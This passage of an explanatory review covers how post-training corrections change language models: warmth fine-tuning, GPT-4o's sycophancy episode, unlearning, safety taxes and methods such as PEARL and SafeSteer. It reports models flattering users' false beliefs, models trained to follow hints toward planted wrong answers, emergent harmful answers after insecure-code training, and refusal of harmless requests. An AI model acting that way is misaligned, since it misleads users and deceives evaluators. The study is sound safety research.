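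The training examples may have contributed. The rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, were to keep every fact the same, but also to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. A model might not learn from a few thousand examples that validating a feeling is different from endorsing a belief. The researchers checked a random sample of only 50 rewritten messages.

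Results from several controls suggest that the increase in errors was not a side effect of poor fine-tuning. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

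In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have got worse too. The comparison is weakest for GPT-4o, because its cold version was prone to sudden drops in performance and the researchers trained it at a lower learning rate than the warm one. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the other two models.

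Instructing the models to be warm, without changing their weights, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses. When users stated wrong beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. At least some of the problem therefore comes from adopting a warm manner, not from damage to what the model knows.

A company that finds its chatbot too cold and trains it to be friendlier should expect some loss of accuracy unless it takes steps to prevent it. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they tested neither idea. Judging by the cold models, training a chatbot to be colder need not reduce its accuracy, though users would lose the warmth.

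### GPT-4o, sycophancy and the loss of warmth

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

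Tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

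OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. Rolling the update back was a safe correction because it involved no new training and restored a model whose behaviour was already familiar to users. But the rollback presumably also undid the update's intended improvements, which involved memory and more recent data.

OpenAI made the next correction, to sycophancy, as part of a much larger change. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training to reduce it. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, and gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced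 it, scored 0.052. In early tests on live conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

The live results are the better evidence, because a model can learn to satisfy the kind of scoring system used in its training. The new model was also more factually accurate. The share of its claims that contained errors was 26 per cent lower than GPT-4o's, and 44 per cent fewer of its responses contained a major error. OpenAI reports no measurement of warmth in its section on sycophancy.

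Many users felt that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. OpenAI soon let paying users go back to GPT-4o.

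These complaints are good evidence that people were upset, but much weaker evidence that reducing sycophancy caused a loss of warmth. OpenAI had replaced the whole model, not just changed one trait. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also admitted that the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer had been broken for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people objected mainly to losing a familiar tool without warning.

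Researchers later sorted the complaints by subject. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), about 27 per cent of 1,482 posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent said the writer relied on it for work or other practical purposes. Some posts did both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered a much larger collection. The most common theme there was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, at 15.3 per cent of classifiable posts, followed by experiences with GPT-4o, at 14.9 per cent. People who joined a campaign to save the model were unlikely to be typical users, so these percentages don't measure how many people noticed a change in warmth.

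*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted that no published study had yet tested the claims behind the campaign. It tested them by comparing generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, users may have been reacting to some other change in the models' manner, or to the loss of a particular companion.

OpenAI responded to the complaints by making GPT-5 friendlier, with changes it called "subtle" in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*. According to Search Engine Journal, Altman said the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more, and one user replied that GPT-5's new kindness was only superficial. The company had already launched four optional personalities with GPT-5. Dataconomy (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that all of them met its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, so the company evidently thought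 a model could change its manner without becoming sycophantic again.

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that adding warmth can make a model agree with more mistakes, but removing that agreement may not remove the warmth. To test this, someone would have to train GPT-4o against sycophancy, change nothing else, and ask people to rate both versions for warmth without knowing which was which.

### Measuring changes across many values

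A developer who doesn't know which other traits a correction might affect could test many of them. Chen and Shen (2026) did this for values in *Value Alignment Tax*, using a psychological theory that sorts human values into ten groups, such as security, tradition, power and hedonism. They divided the groups into 56 narrower values and created 29,568 test items, each pairing a social situation with an action that supported or violated one of those values. Models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to change one value.

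Chen and Shen converted the ratings to scores between −1 and 1. The gain is the average change in the value they were trying to alter. To measure side effects, they calculated the correlation between the changes in each pair of values across the test items, then combined the correlations:

coupling = √(Σ R²) / √10

R is the correlation between a pair of values, and 10 is the number of values. A high score means that when one value shifts in a given situation, others tend to shift with it.

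The researchers first tried to change four values in four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. Gains ranged from −0.18, a change in the wrong direction, to 0.83, while coupling scores ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15. For hedonism with eight examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a gain of 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini had a gain of 0.06, yet both had a coupling score of 0.13.

Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different amounts of coupling, and that conformity, tradition and security were often among the most strongly coupled values. But the coupling looks weak. Scores this low are possible only if the sum excludes each value's perfect correlation with itself. With ten values, a score of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values, so knowing how one value changed in a situation would barely help predict how another changed.

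The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to place less weight on power, and tested it at six points during training. With DPO, the best gain was 0.125, with a coupling score of 0.131. With ordinary fine-tuning, the best gain was 0.029, with a coupling score of 0.112. The paper's discussion attributes the higher gain to fine-tuning, which is inconsistent with these figures. Based on the figures, DPO seems to have changed the target more and coupled the values slightly more, but one small model is not enough to establish a rule.

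A correlation can also miss the side effect that would worry a developer most, which is a uniform drop in another value. If a correction made a model care less about tradition by the same amount in every situation, the coupling score would not register it, because the drop would not vary with anything. The paper defines a simpler measure that would register it by dividing the average change in the other value by the size of the gain. If a correction raised security by 0.2 and lowered tradition by 0.05, this measure would be −0.25 for tradition, or a quarter of a point lost for every point gained.

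## Whether the ability is gone or only no longer shown

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, shows large changes in GPT-4, but most of them look more like suppression than lost abilities. The study was released in July 2023 and published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* the following year. When it was released, many regular users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and many readers took the study as proof.

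### Prime numbers

OpenAI offered developers dated versions of its models, so researchers could ask the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent.

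Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could get full marks by always saying yes. Suppose a model says "prime" with probability s, whatever the number is. On a test made up only of primes, it scores s. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites (numbers that are not prime), it scores

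½s + ½(1 − s) = ½

The original test therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that likes to say yes.

The original test had used only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composites. The March version almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed. The March version's written working supports this conclusion. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try, up to 139, then wrote that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's later training data might have contained fewer primes, but nobody outside the company could check.

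Their composites were unusually hard, however. To rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, they left out every number with a factor below 30, which excluded about nineteen in twenty composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composites to their own test, including easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version correctly rejected because it was even. The March version scored 84 per cent on the whole test, and the June version 51 per cent. If half the numbers were prime, guessing would explain the June score but not the March one. The March version probably had a modest ability to spot easy composites but still called the hard ones prime.

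The researchers had also told both versions to think step by step, but the June version answered with only a yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they repeated the test, but thought the missing steps made little difference, because the March version's steps mostly didn't affect its answers.

### Counting happy numbers

A later experiment by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is harder to dismiss, because it required a count instead of a yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The researchers asked 500 questions about how many happy numbers were in a short range, such as 3,904 to 3,912.

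| GPT-4 version | Accuracy without a request for steps | Accuracy with a request for steps | Average length of answer with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% | 2,164 characters |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% | 10 characters |

About a third of the ranges contained exactly one happy number, and the June version answered "one" roughly three-quarters of the time. Its score of 35.2 per cent is barely higher than the score for always answering "one".

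This time, writing out steps clearly helped the March version. Without a request for them, it did slightly worse than the June version. The ability to count happy numbers depended on writing long answers, and the June version had stopped writing them. GPT-3.5's answers, by contrast, became more than 60 per cent longer between March and June, and its accuracy rose from 30.6 to 48.2 per cent.

OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed in GPT-4. If it had been trying to make the model less wordy, this would be a real case of an ability that depended on a quirk. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that new limits on what the model could say might have accidentally made it less talkative about mathematics. The June version refused more questions, which fits her suggestion but doesn't confirm it. It answered 5 per cent of a set of sensitive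 questions, down from 21 per cent, and 22.1 per cent of the questions in an opinion survey, down from 97.6 per cent.

The table also omits the most useful number, the June version's accuracy at counting when it did write out its steps. If a different prompt had made it write them out and its accuracy had returned to about 84 per cent, that would show the ability was only suppressed. If it had written out the steps and got them wrong, that would show the update had damaged the calculation itself. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out GPT-4's capabilities, but this was a comment on the study in general, not a measurement of this task.

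### Code that was right but would not run

The researchers also gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent the answers straight to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52 per cent of the March version's answers and only 10 per cent of the June version's.

The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its programs. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the original study for not checking whether the code between the marks was correct. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed everything except the code, 70 per cent of the June version's answers passed, compared with 52 per cent for the March version. This turned the 42-point fall in the original study into an 18-point rise. The rise amounts to only nine problems, so luck may explain part of it,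 but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, though, because the prompt asked for only code and it added other marks. Software that ran its answers automatically would suddenly have stopped working. Removing the marks takes a line or two of code, but somebody first has to work out what went wrong.

### Ability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a given prompt. On their account, a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive for developers to repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring capabilities out or suppress them. We should therefore expect an updated model to behave differently while its capabilities stay much the same.

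This is a sensible starting assumption, but the GPT-4 tests can't confirm it, because they measured only behaviour. Whether an ability is lost or only suppressed matters less to users than to researchers, because a user who has spent weeks finding prompts that work has to start again either way when the model changes. It matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to do next, because a suppressed ability may need only a better instruction, while a lost one needs more training or a return to the old version.

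### Looking beneath the behaviour

Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning removes abilities by studying small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) used networks compiled from short programs and networks trained on artificial tasks such as counting letters. They fine-tuned these networks until an ability seemed to disappear, then looked for what was left of it.

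Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left most of the old ability in place. It had added what they call a "wrapper", a small change on top of the original computation that altered the output. When they removed a few well-chosen parts of the network, the old ability often came back. Retraining also restored it much faster than a comparable network could learn it for the first time.

The pruning result is persuasive because deleting parts of a network seems unlikely to teach it anything. But the researchers used examples of the old task to choose which parts to delete, and a search like that can have some of the same effect as training. The networks were also tiny compared with commercial models. A large model put through months of post-training may change much more deeply.

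In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied facts instead of procedures. They taught a small model details about thousands of invented people, such as birthdays and employers, then trained it on a new group. Within about 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly perfect to around 10 per cent.

When the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the first group of invented people, its accuracy on the other half rose above 90 per cent. The model could not have worked out one invented person's birthday from another's, so it must still have stored the facts it had seemed to forget. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps of the new training had disrupted how the model responded to the old kind of question, and they call the result spurious forgetting.

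The researchers also prevented some of the loss by keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed during the new training. Accuracy on the old facts was then about 44 per cent instead of 11. More than half of the answers were still wrong, but freezing those layers is an easy precaution for a developer who wants to change how a model answers without disturbing the facts it has learned.

Some of the 2026 results described earlier suggest, though only indirectly, that suppression occurs in larger models too. Models that kept comparing time to a river could still list other metaphors, and instructing a model to be warm caused some of the same errors as training it to be warm.

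This evidence doesn't show that post-training always changes only a model's outward behavior. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers test models and make them safe. They treat the idea that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations as a hypothesis about particular models and kinds of training, not a settled explanation. That caution seems right. Jain and colleagues chose networks simple enough to examine in detail, and Zheng and colleagues chose facts that a model can't relearn by inference. Those choices make the experiments convincing but also make it risky to assume that every ability behaves the same way.

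Some abilities are still likely to be lost, because abilities share weights. In a short course of fine-tuning, the quickest way for a network to fit the new training data may be to learn a wrapper, a change that suppresses an ability without removing the computation behind it. Longer fine-tuning could slowly degrade that computation.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is a severe test of how deep a correction goes, because the developer is trying to destroy the knowledge. Even so, researchers have often found that supposedly unlearned knowledge returns after a little further training, far less than it would take to teach the subject from nothing. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examines one popular method, RMU, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

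In these cases, the correction had mainly kept the model from using knowledge it still had. This is a problem for developers who rely on unlearning for safety, because low scores on a test of hazardous knowledge don't show that the knowledge is gone. Models trained without the hazardous text, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, are a safer choice.

The same finding is encouraging for a developer who has accidentally damaged a valued ability. If deliberate attempts to remove knowledge often leave it recoverable, an accidental loss may be recoverable too. But unlearning methods are designed to act on a narrow target and leave everything else alone, so a long, careless course of fine-tuning could do more lasting harm than they do.

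### Testing with better prompts

The easiest test is to change the prompt. The developer can ask for written steps, show the model a worked example, or request several answers at once, as Verbalized Sampling does. If the ability comes back, the correction didn't destroy it.

That conclusion is justified only if the prompt didn't supply the ability. A worked example of a happy number could teach the method to a model that never had it. To check, the developer can give the same prompt to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model also succeeds, the ability came from the prompt.

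Luck can also mislead a developer who tries many prompts. A model that is purely guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right with any one prompt. If the developer tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one prompt scores that well. The developer should therefore choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure the ability on another.

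The old model needs equally careful prompting. If the developer spends a week improving prompts for the corrected model but tests the old one with a single careless prompt, the comparison could easily hide a real loss of ability.

Failed prompts are weak evidence that an ability is gone, because some suppressed abilities may not respond to any prompt. The model with the invented biographies answered only after it was retrained.

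### Testing with brief retraining

Retraining can reach abilities that prompts can't. Its weakness is that any model might learn the task from the new examples, so a recovery means little without a comparison. The best comparison is with a model of the same size and general education that never had the ability. We can then calculate how much training the corrected model saves:

saving = 1 − n_corrected / n_new

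Here n_corrected is the number of examples the corrected model needs to reach a chosen score, and n_new is the number the comparison model needs.

The invoice model lost its ability to add when the correction removed its dots. If it needs 50 examples to add correctly again and the comparison model needs 2,000, it needs 97.5 per cent fewer, and most of what it needed for addition must have survived the correction. If it needs 1,800, that is only 10 per cent fewer, and the correction probably destroyed most of the ability.

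A large saving in retraining doesn't prove that the whole ability survived. The invoice model might relearn its task faster because it can still read columns of figures, even if it can no longer add them. For facts, the developer can avoid this problem as Zheng and colleagues did, by retraining the model on facts about some people and testing it on facts about others. This method is less conclusive for a skill, because practice on some sums can teach a model to do others.

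A small saving is the best available evidence that an ability has gone, but it isn't proof, because the correction might have made the network slower to learn anything. The developer can check this by teaching both models an unrelated new task and seeing whether the corrected one learns that more slowly too.

The comparison model is the expensive part, because for a large commercial model it could mean repeating pretraining without the relevant text. A developer may instead have to use a smaller pair of models and hope that the result carries over to the large one.

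### Inspecting the activations

A developer can also look for the ability inside the network. If the invoice model prints the wrong total, the developer can train a probe to predict the correct total from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on invoices that weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information needed for the total.

However, the probe may be doing the addition itself. The invoice amounts are almost certainly somewhere in the activations, and a powerful enough probe could learn to add them up. A simple linear probe is less likely to do this. Running the same probe on a model that never learned to add shows how much the probe can do alone. If the probe fails, the total may still be there, stored in a form that the probe can't read.

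Even a successful probe shows only that the information is there; the rest of the network may no longer be able to use it. One way to test this is to run the old and corrected versions on the same invoice and copy the old version's activations at one layer into the corrected version. If the corrected version then prints the right total, its later layers still work and the fault is earlier in the network. If it still prints the wrong total, something in the later layers has changed, either a damaged calculation or a wrapper that overrides the result.

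Copying activations can also make a lost ability look intact. If the developer copies them from a layer where the old version has already added the amounts, the corrected version only has to output the total. The developer should start with the earliest layers, where the old version has read the amounts but not yet combined them, and work forwards. The first layer from which copying produces the right total gives a rough idea of how much of the calculation the corrected version can still do.

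## Choosing a correction and checking what it cost

Two corrections can remove the same quirk but do very different amounts of harm to the system's abilities. Choosing one that does little harm takes less work than diagnosing a lost ability afterwards.

### Two planted flaws

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections on models the researchers had deliberately made flawed, so they knew exactly what to remove.

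The first flaw was cheating. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four-fifths of them with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Some hints were statements that a professor had given the answer, and others looked like code from a marking program. The training answers included reasoning that mentioned the hint and then followed it. After training, the models switched to the hinted wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time on questions they could answer correctly without a hint.

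The second flaw came from fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a known way to cause emergent misalignment. The model then gave harmful answers to 29.5 per cent of open-ended prompts unrelated to programming.

A developer can target the cheating directly, because the hint shows when it will happen. The researchers used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. Nothing in a prompt shows when the second flaw will appear, so they corrected it with 500 general safety examples written by another model.

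They judged each correction by three criteria: how much of the bad behaviour it removed, whether the behaviour stayed away after further training, and how well the model kept its general ability. For the cheating, they compared six methods:

- Fine-tuning trained the model on the honest answers.
- Gradient ascent made the cheating answers less likely while continuing to train the model on ordinary ones.
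- Prefix fine-tuning gave the model the opening of a cheating answer and trained it to continue with a fixed sentence of regret and an honest answer.
- GRPO rewarded right answers and penalised the planted ones.
- A fifth method ran GRPO after a short round of fine-tuning.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a variant of GRPO.

The table shows the model's accuracy on 200 questions, without and with hints, and its cheating rate. The cheating rate is how often the model gave the planted wrong answer when it had a hint, counting only the questions it answered correctly without one.

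| Version | GPT-OSS, no hint | GPT-OSS, hint | GPT-OSS, cheating | Qwen, no hint | Qwen, hint | Qwen, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Flawed | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
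| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

In GPT-OSS, every correction raised accuracy without hints from 45.5 per cent to between 56 and 59 per cent, close to the original score. The ability to answer ordinary questions therefore did not depend on cheating. The methods differed by only five or six questions on this measure, so the differences between them mean little.

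In Qwen, the choice of method mattered much more. Plain GRPO cut accuracy without hints from 46.8 to 25.1 per cent and left the cheating in place. GRPO needs some attempts at a question to be better than others, but the flawed Qwen answered only 9.7 per cent of the hinted questions correctly. If each attempt had that chance of being right, about two-thirds of groups of four would contain no right answer. A short round of fine-tuning before GRPO solved this problem, but left the model less accurate without hints than fine-tuning alone did.

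Gradient ascent gave Qwen the lowest cheating rate, at 0.6 per cent, but the model also got fewer than 1 per cent of the hinted questions right, far worse than guessing. He et al. note that gradient ascent made models' responses incoherent. A developer who compared only cheating rates would have chosen this method.

The failed GRPO run also shows that an apparent loss of ability can be misleading. The researchers trained that version of Qwen on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the cheating. Its accuracy without hints rose from 25.1 to 50.8 per cent, slightly above the 47.9 per cent that the fine-tuned version reached after the same training. GRPO had probably suppressed most of the missing ability rather than destroyed it, although the reasoning examples may have retaught the model some of it.

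### Practising recovery from a bad start

PEARL stands for prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning. Earlier research found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has already begun a bad answer may well finish it. Ordinary GRPO gives the model little practice at recovering, because a partly corrected model rarely starts a bad answer during training.

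In PEARL, the developer creates the bad starts by collecting cheating answers from the flawed model and cutting each one off at a random point. During training, the model continues these fragments and also answers some questions from the beginning. When the model continues a fragment, the algorithm rewards only what it writes after the fragment, and compares each continuation only with others from the same fragment.

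To test how long the corrections lasted, He and colleagues trained the corrected models on the bad behaviour again. After 2,000 examples of cheating, GPT-OSS cheated 21.8 per cent of the time if PEARL had corrected it, compared with about 36 per cent after fine-tuning or GRPO. The gap was wider for the flaw that came from insecure code:

| Correction | Harmful answers after correction | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
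|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Prefix fine-tuning used the same kind of bad openings as PEARL, but its effect wore off quickly. PEARL's lasting benefit therefore seems to come from having the model recover and reach a good answer on its own, not just from exposing it to bad openings.

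Fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when the researchers retrained Qwen on 2,000 examples of cheating, perhaps because the fine-tuning examples targeted the hints so directly. For the insecure-code flaw, plain GRPO without the initial fine-tuning left only 0.25 per cent of answers harmful, against 0.13 per cent for PEARL, so the two were almost equal at first. PEARL can also require up to three times as many practice answers as GRPO. When GRPO had the same number, its correction still wore off more, but the difference after 18,000 examples was only 1.5 per cent for GRPO against 0.12 per cent for PEARL. PEARL also needs software that can recognise the quirk, which may be hard to build for a subtle one.

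The researchers planted both flaws through brief fine-tuning, and neither flaw helped with the questions used to measure ability. Their comparison is therefore good evidence about whether a correction damages unrelated abilities, but it could not have shown whether removing a quirk destroys an ability that depends on it.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning may do less harm than fine-tuning because the model learns from its own answers. Fine-tuning on answers from another source can change the model's behaviour much more.

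In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by teaching a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools, and teaching a simulated robot to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared how much each had learned with how much it had forgotten. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed. Fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but the models forgot much more, especially when they learned mathematics.

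A simple example shows why. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and has to answer with any even digit. Its old probabilities are 0.5 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.3 for "9", which is wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards every even digit equally has no reason to prefer "4" or "8". In the ideal case, it removes the "9" and scales up the other two to 0.71 and 0.29. By the formula for KL divergence used in preference training, the model has moved

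log(1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the fine-tuning data label every even digit "8". The model learns to answer "8" every time and moves

log(1 / 0.2) ≈ 1.61

Both versions are always right, but the second has moved more than four times as far from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the correct solution nearest to the starting model.

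They then asked whether this distance predicts forgetting. Of the measures they tried, the best was

D = average of Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where q is the old model, p is the new one, and the average runs over prompts from the new task. This is the KL divergence with the old and new models swapped. A developer can compute it without testing any old ability.

A small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and was then tested on how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence from the old model explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the small network least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement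 learning's advantage came from staying close to the old model, not from the algorithm itself. The researchers do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same difference. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. The loss is the average drop in performance on other tasks, so a negative number means a slight improvement.

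| Trained on | Fine-tuning, gain | Fine-tuning, loss | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The answers for fine-tuning came from a larger model. When the researchers instead used the smaller model's own correct answers, generated once before training, it still forgot a lot. But when they had it generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

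Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so it is better to treat a large shift as a reason to test more carefully than as a measurement of the harm.

Both groups taught models new skills, and removing a quirk may not work the same way. They also measured accuracy, which would miss the loss of variety that preference training can cause. GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B shows that a model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are good.

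### The price of safety training

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the experiment compared two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

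Two sets are too few to establish that safer models must be less capable, and the sets may have differed in other ways, such as how much reasoning their answers contained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

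*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax through the change in reasoning performance:

Δ = J(after) − J(before)

J is the model's reasoning performance, and there is a tax whenever Δ is negative. The paper attributes the whole drop to safety training. The drop would not have happened without that training, but the formula can't show whether the model lost ability because it became safer or because any training of that length would have harmed it.

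Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, tried to reduce the tax by changing as little as possible. Their method has three steps:

1. They find a direction in the activations associated with refusing, and add it to a copy of the model. This copy, called the teacher, refuses everything, including harmless requests.
2. They compare the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's and pick the 50 tokens that the refusal direction promotes most consistently.
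3. The model being corrected writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but the loss counts only those 50 tokens.

The table compares SafeSteer with some earlier methods on two models. The harmful figure is the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the ability figure is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics and programming.

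| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, ability | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | Llama-3.2-3B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.59% | 68.90 | 5.26% | 63.61 |
| W-DOOR | 8.93% | 54.21 | 3.50% | 34.04 |
| MoCAN | 4.92% | 68.44 | 2.74% | 57.79 |
| BFPO | 3.75% | 69.48 | 5.34% | 63.07 |
| NSPO | 4.68% | 68.86 | 5.35% | 63.21 |
| SafeSteer | 1.48% | 69.17 | 4.06% | 62.86 |

SafeSteer clearly did best on Qwen. On Llama, MoCAN made the model safer but lowered its ability score by nearly 6 points, while SafeSteer lowered it by less than 1. NSPO, which uses a form of gradient projection, preserved ability in both models but didn't make either of them safer.

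The researchers claim that limiting the changes to 50 tokens "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax", but their results show a small one. The score for following instructions fell by 0.9 to 2 points in all four models they tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average doesn't show this fall because the school mathematics score rose. The five tests also don't directly measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests, which is an obvious risk when its teacher refuses everything.

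### Searching for unexpected side effects

A developer can test only the abilities that come to mind. Two recent tools look for changes that nobody thought to test for.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare a model's activations before and after a change. They run about 200 million tokens of ordinary text through both versions and train a separate network to break the activations into features that the two versions can share. They then measure which features became stronger or weaker. A language model describes each changed feature based on the texts that activate it most, and assigns it to a subject such as chemistry.

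They tested the tool on models that had undergone unlearning with RMU, checking whether it identified the subjects in which the models' scores had fallen. They report 92 to 98 per cent accuracy for three models, against 47 per cent for random choice. But the figures are inconsistent. One table gives an accuracy of 92.2 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent, which would mean the tool missed more than a third of the affected subjects. For emergent misalignment, the introduction gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and the table gives 68.2 per cent. The tool may help suggest what to test, but subjects it doesn't list may also have been affected.

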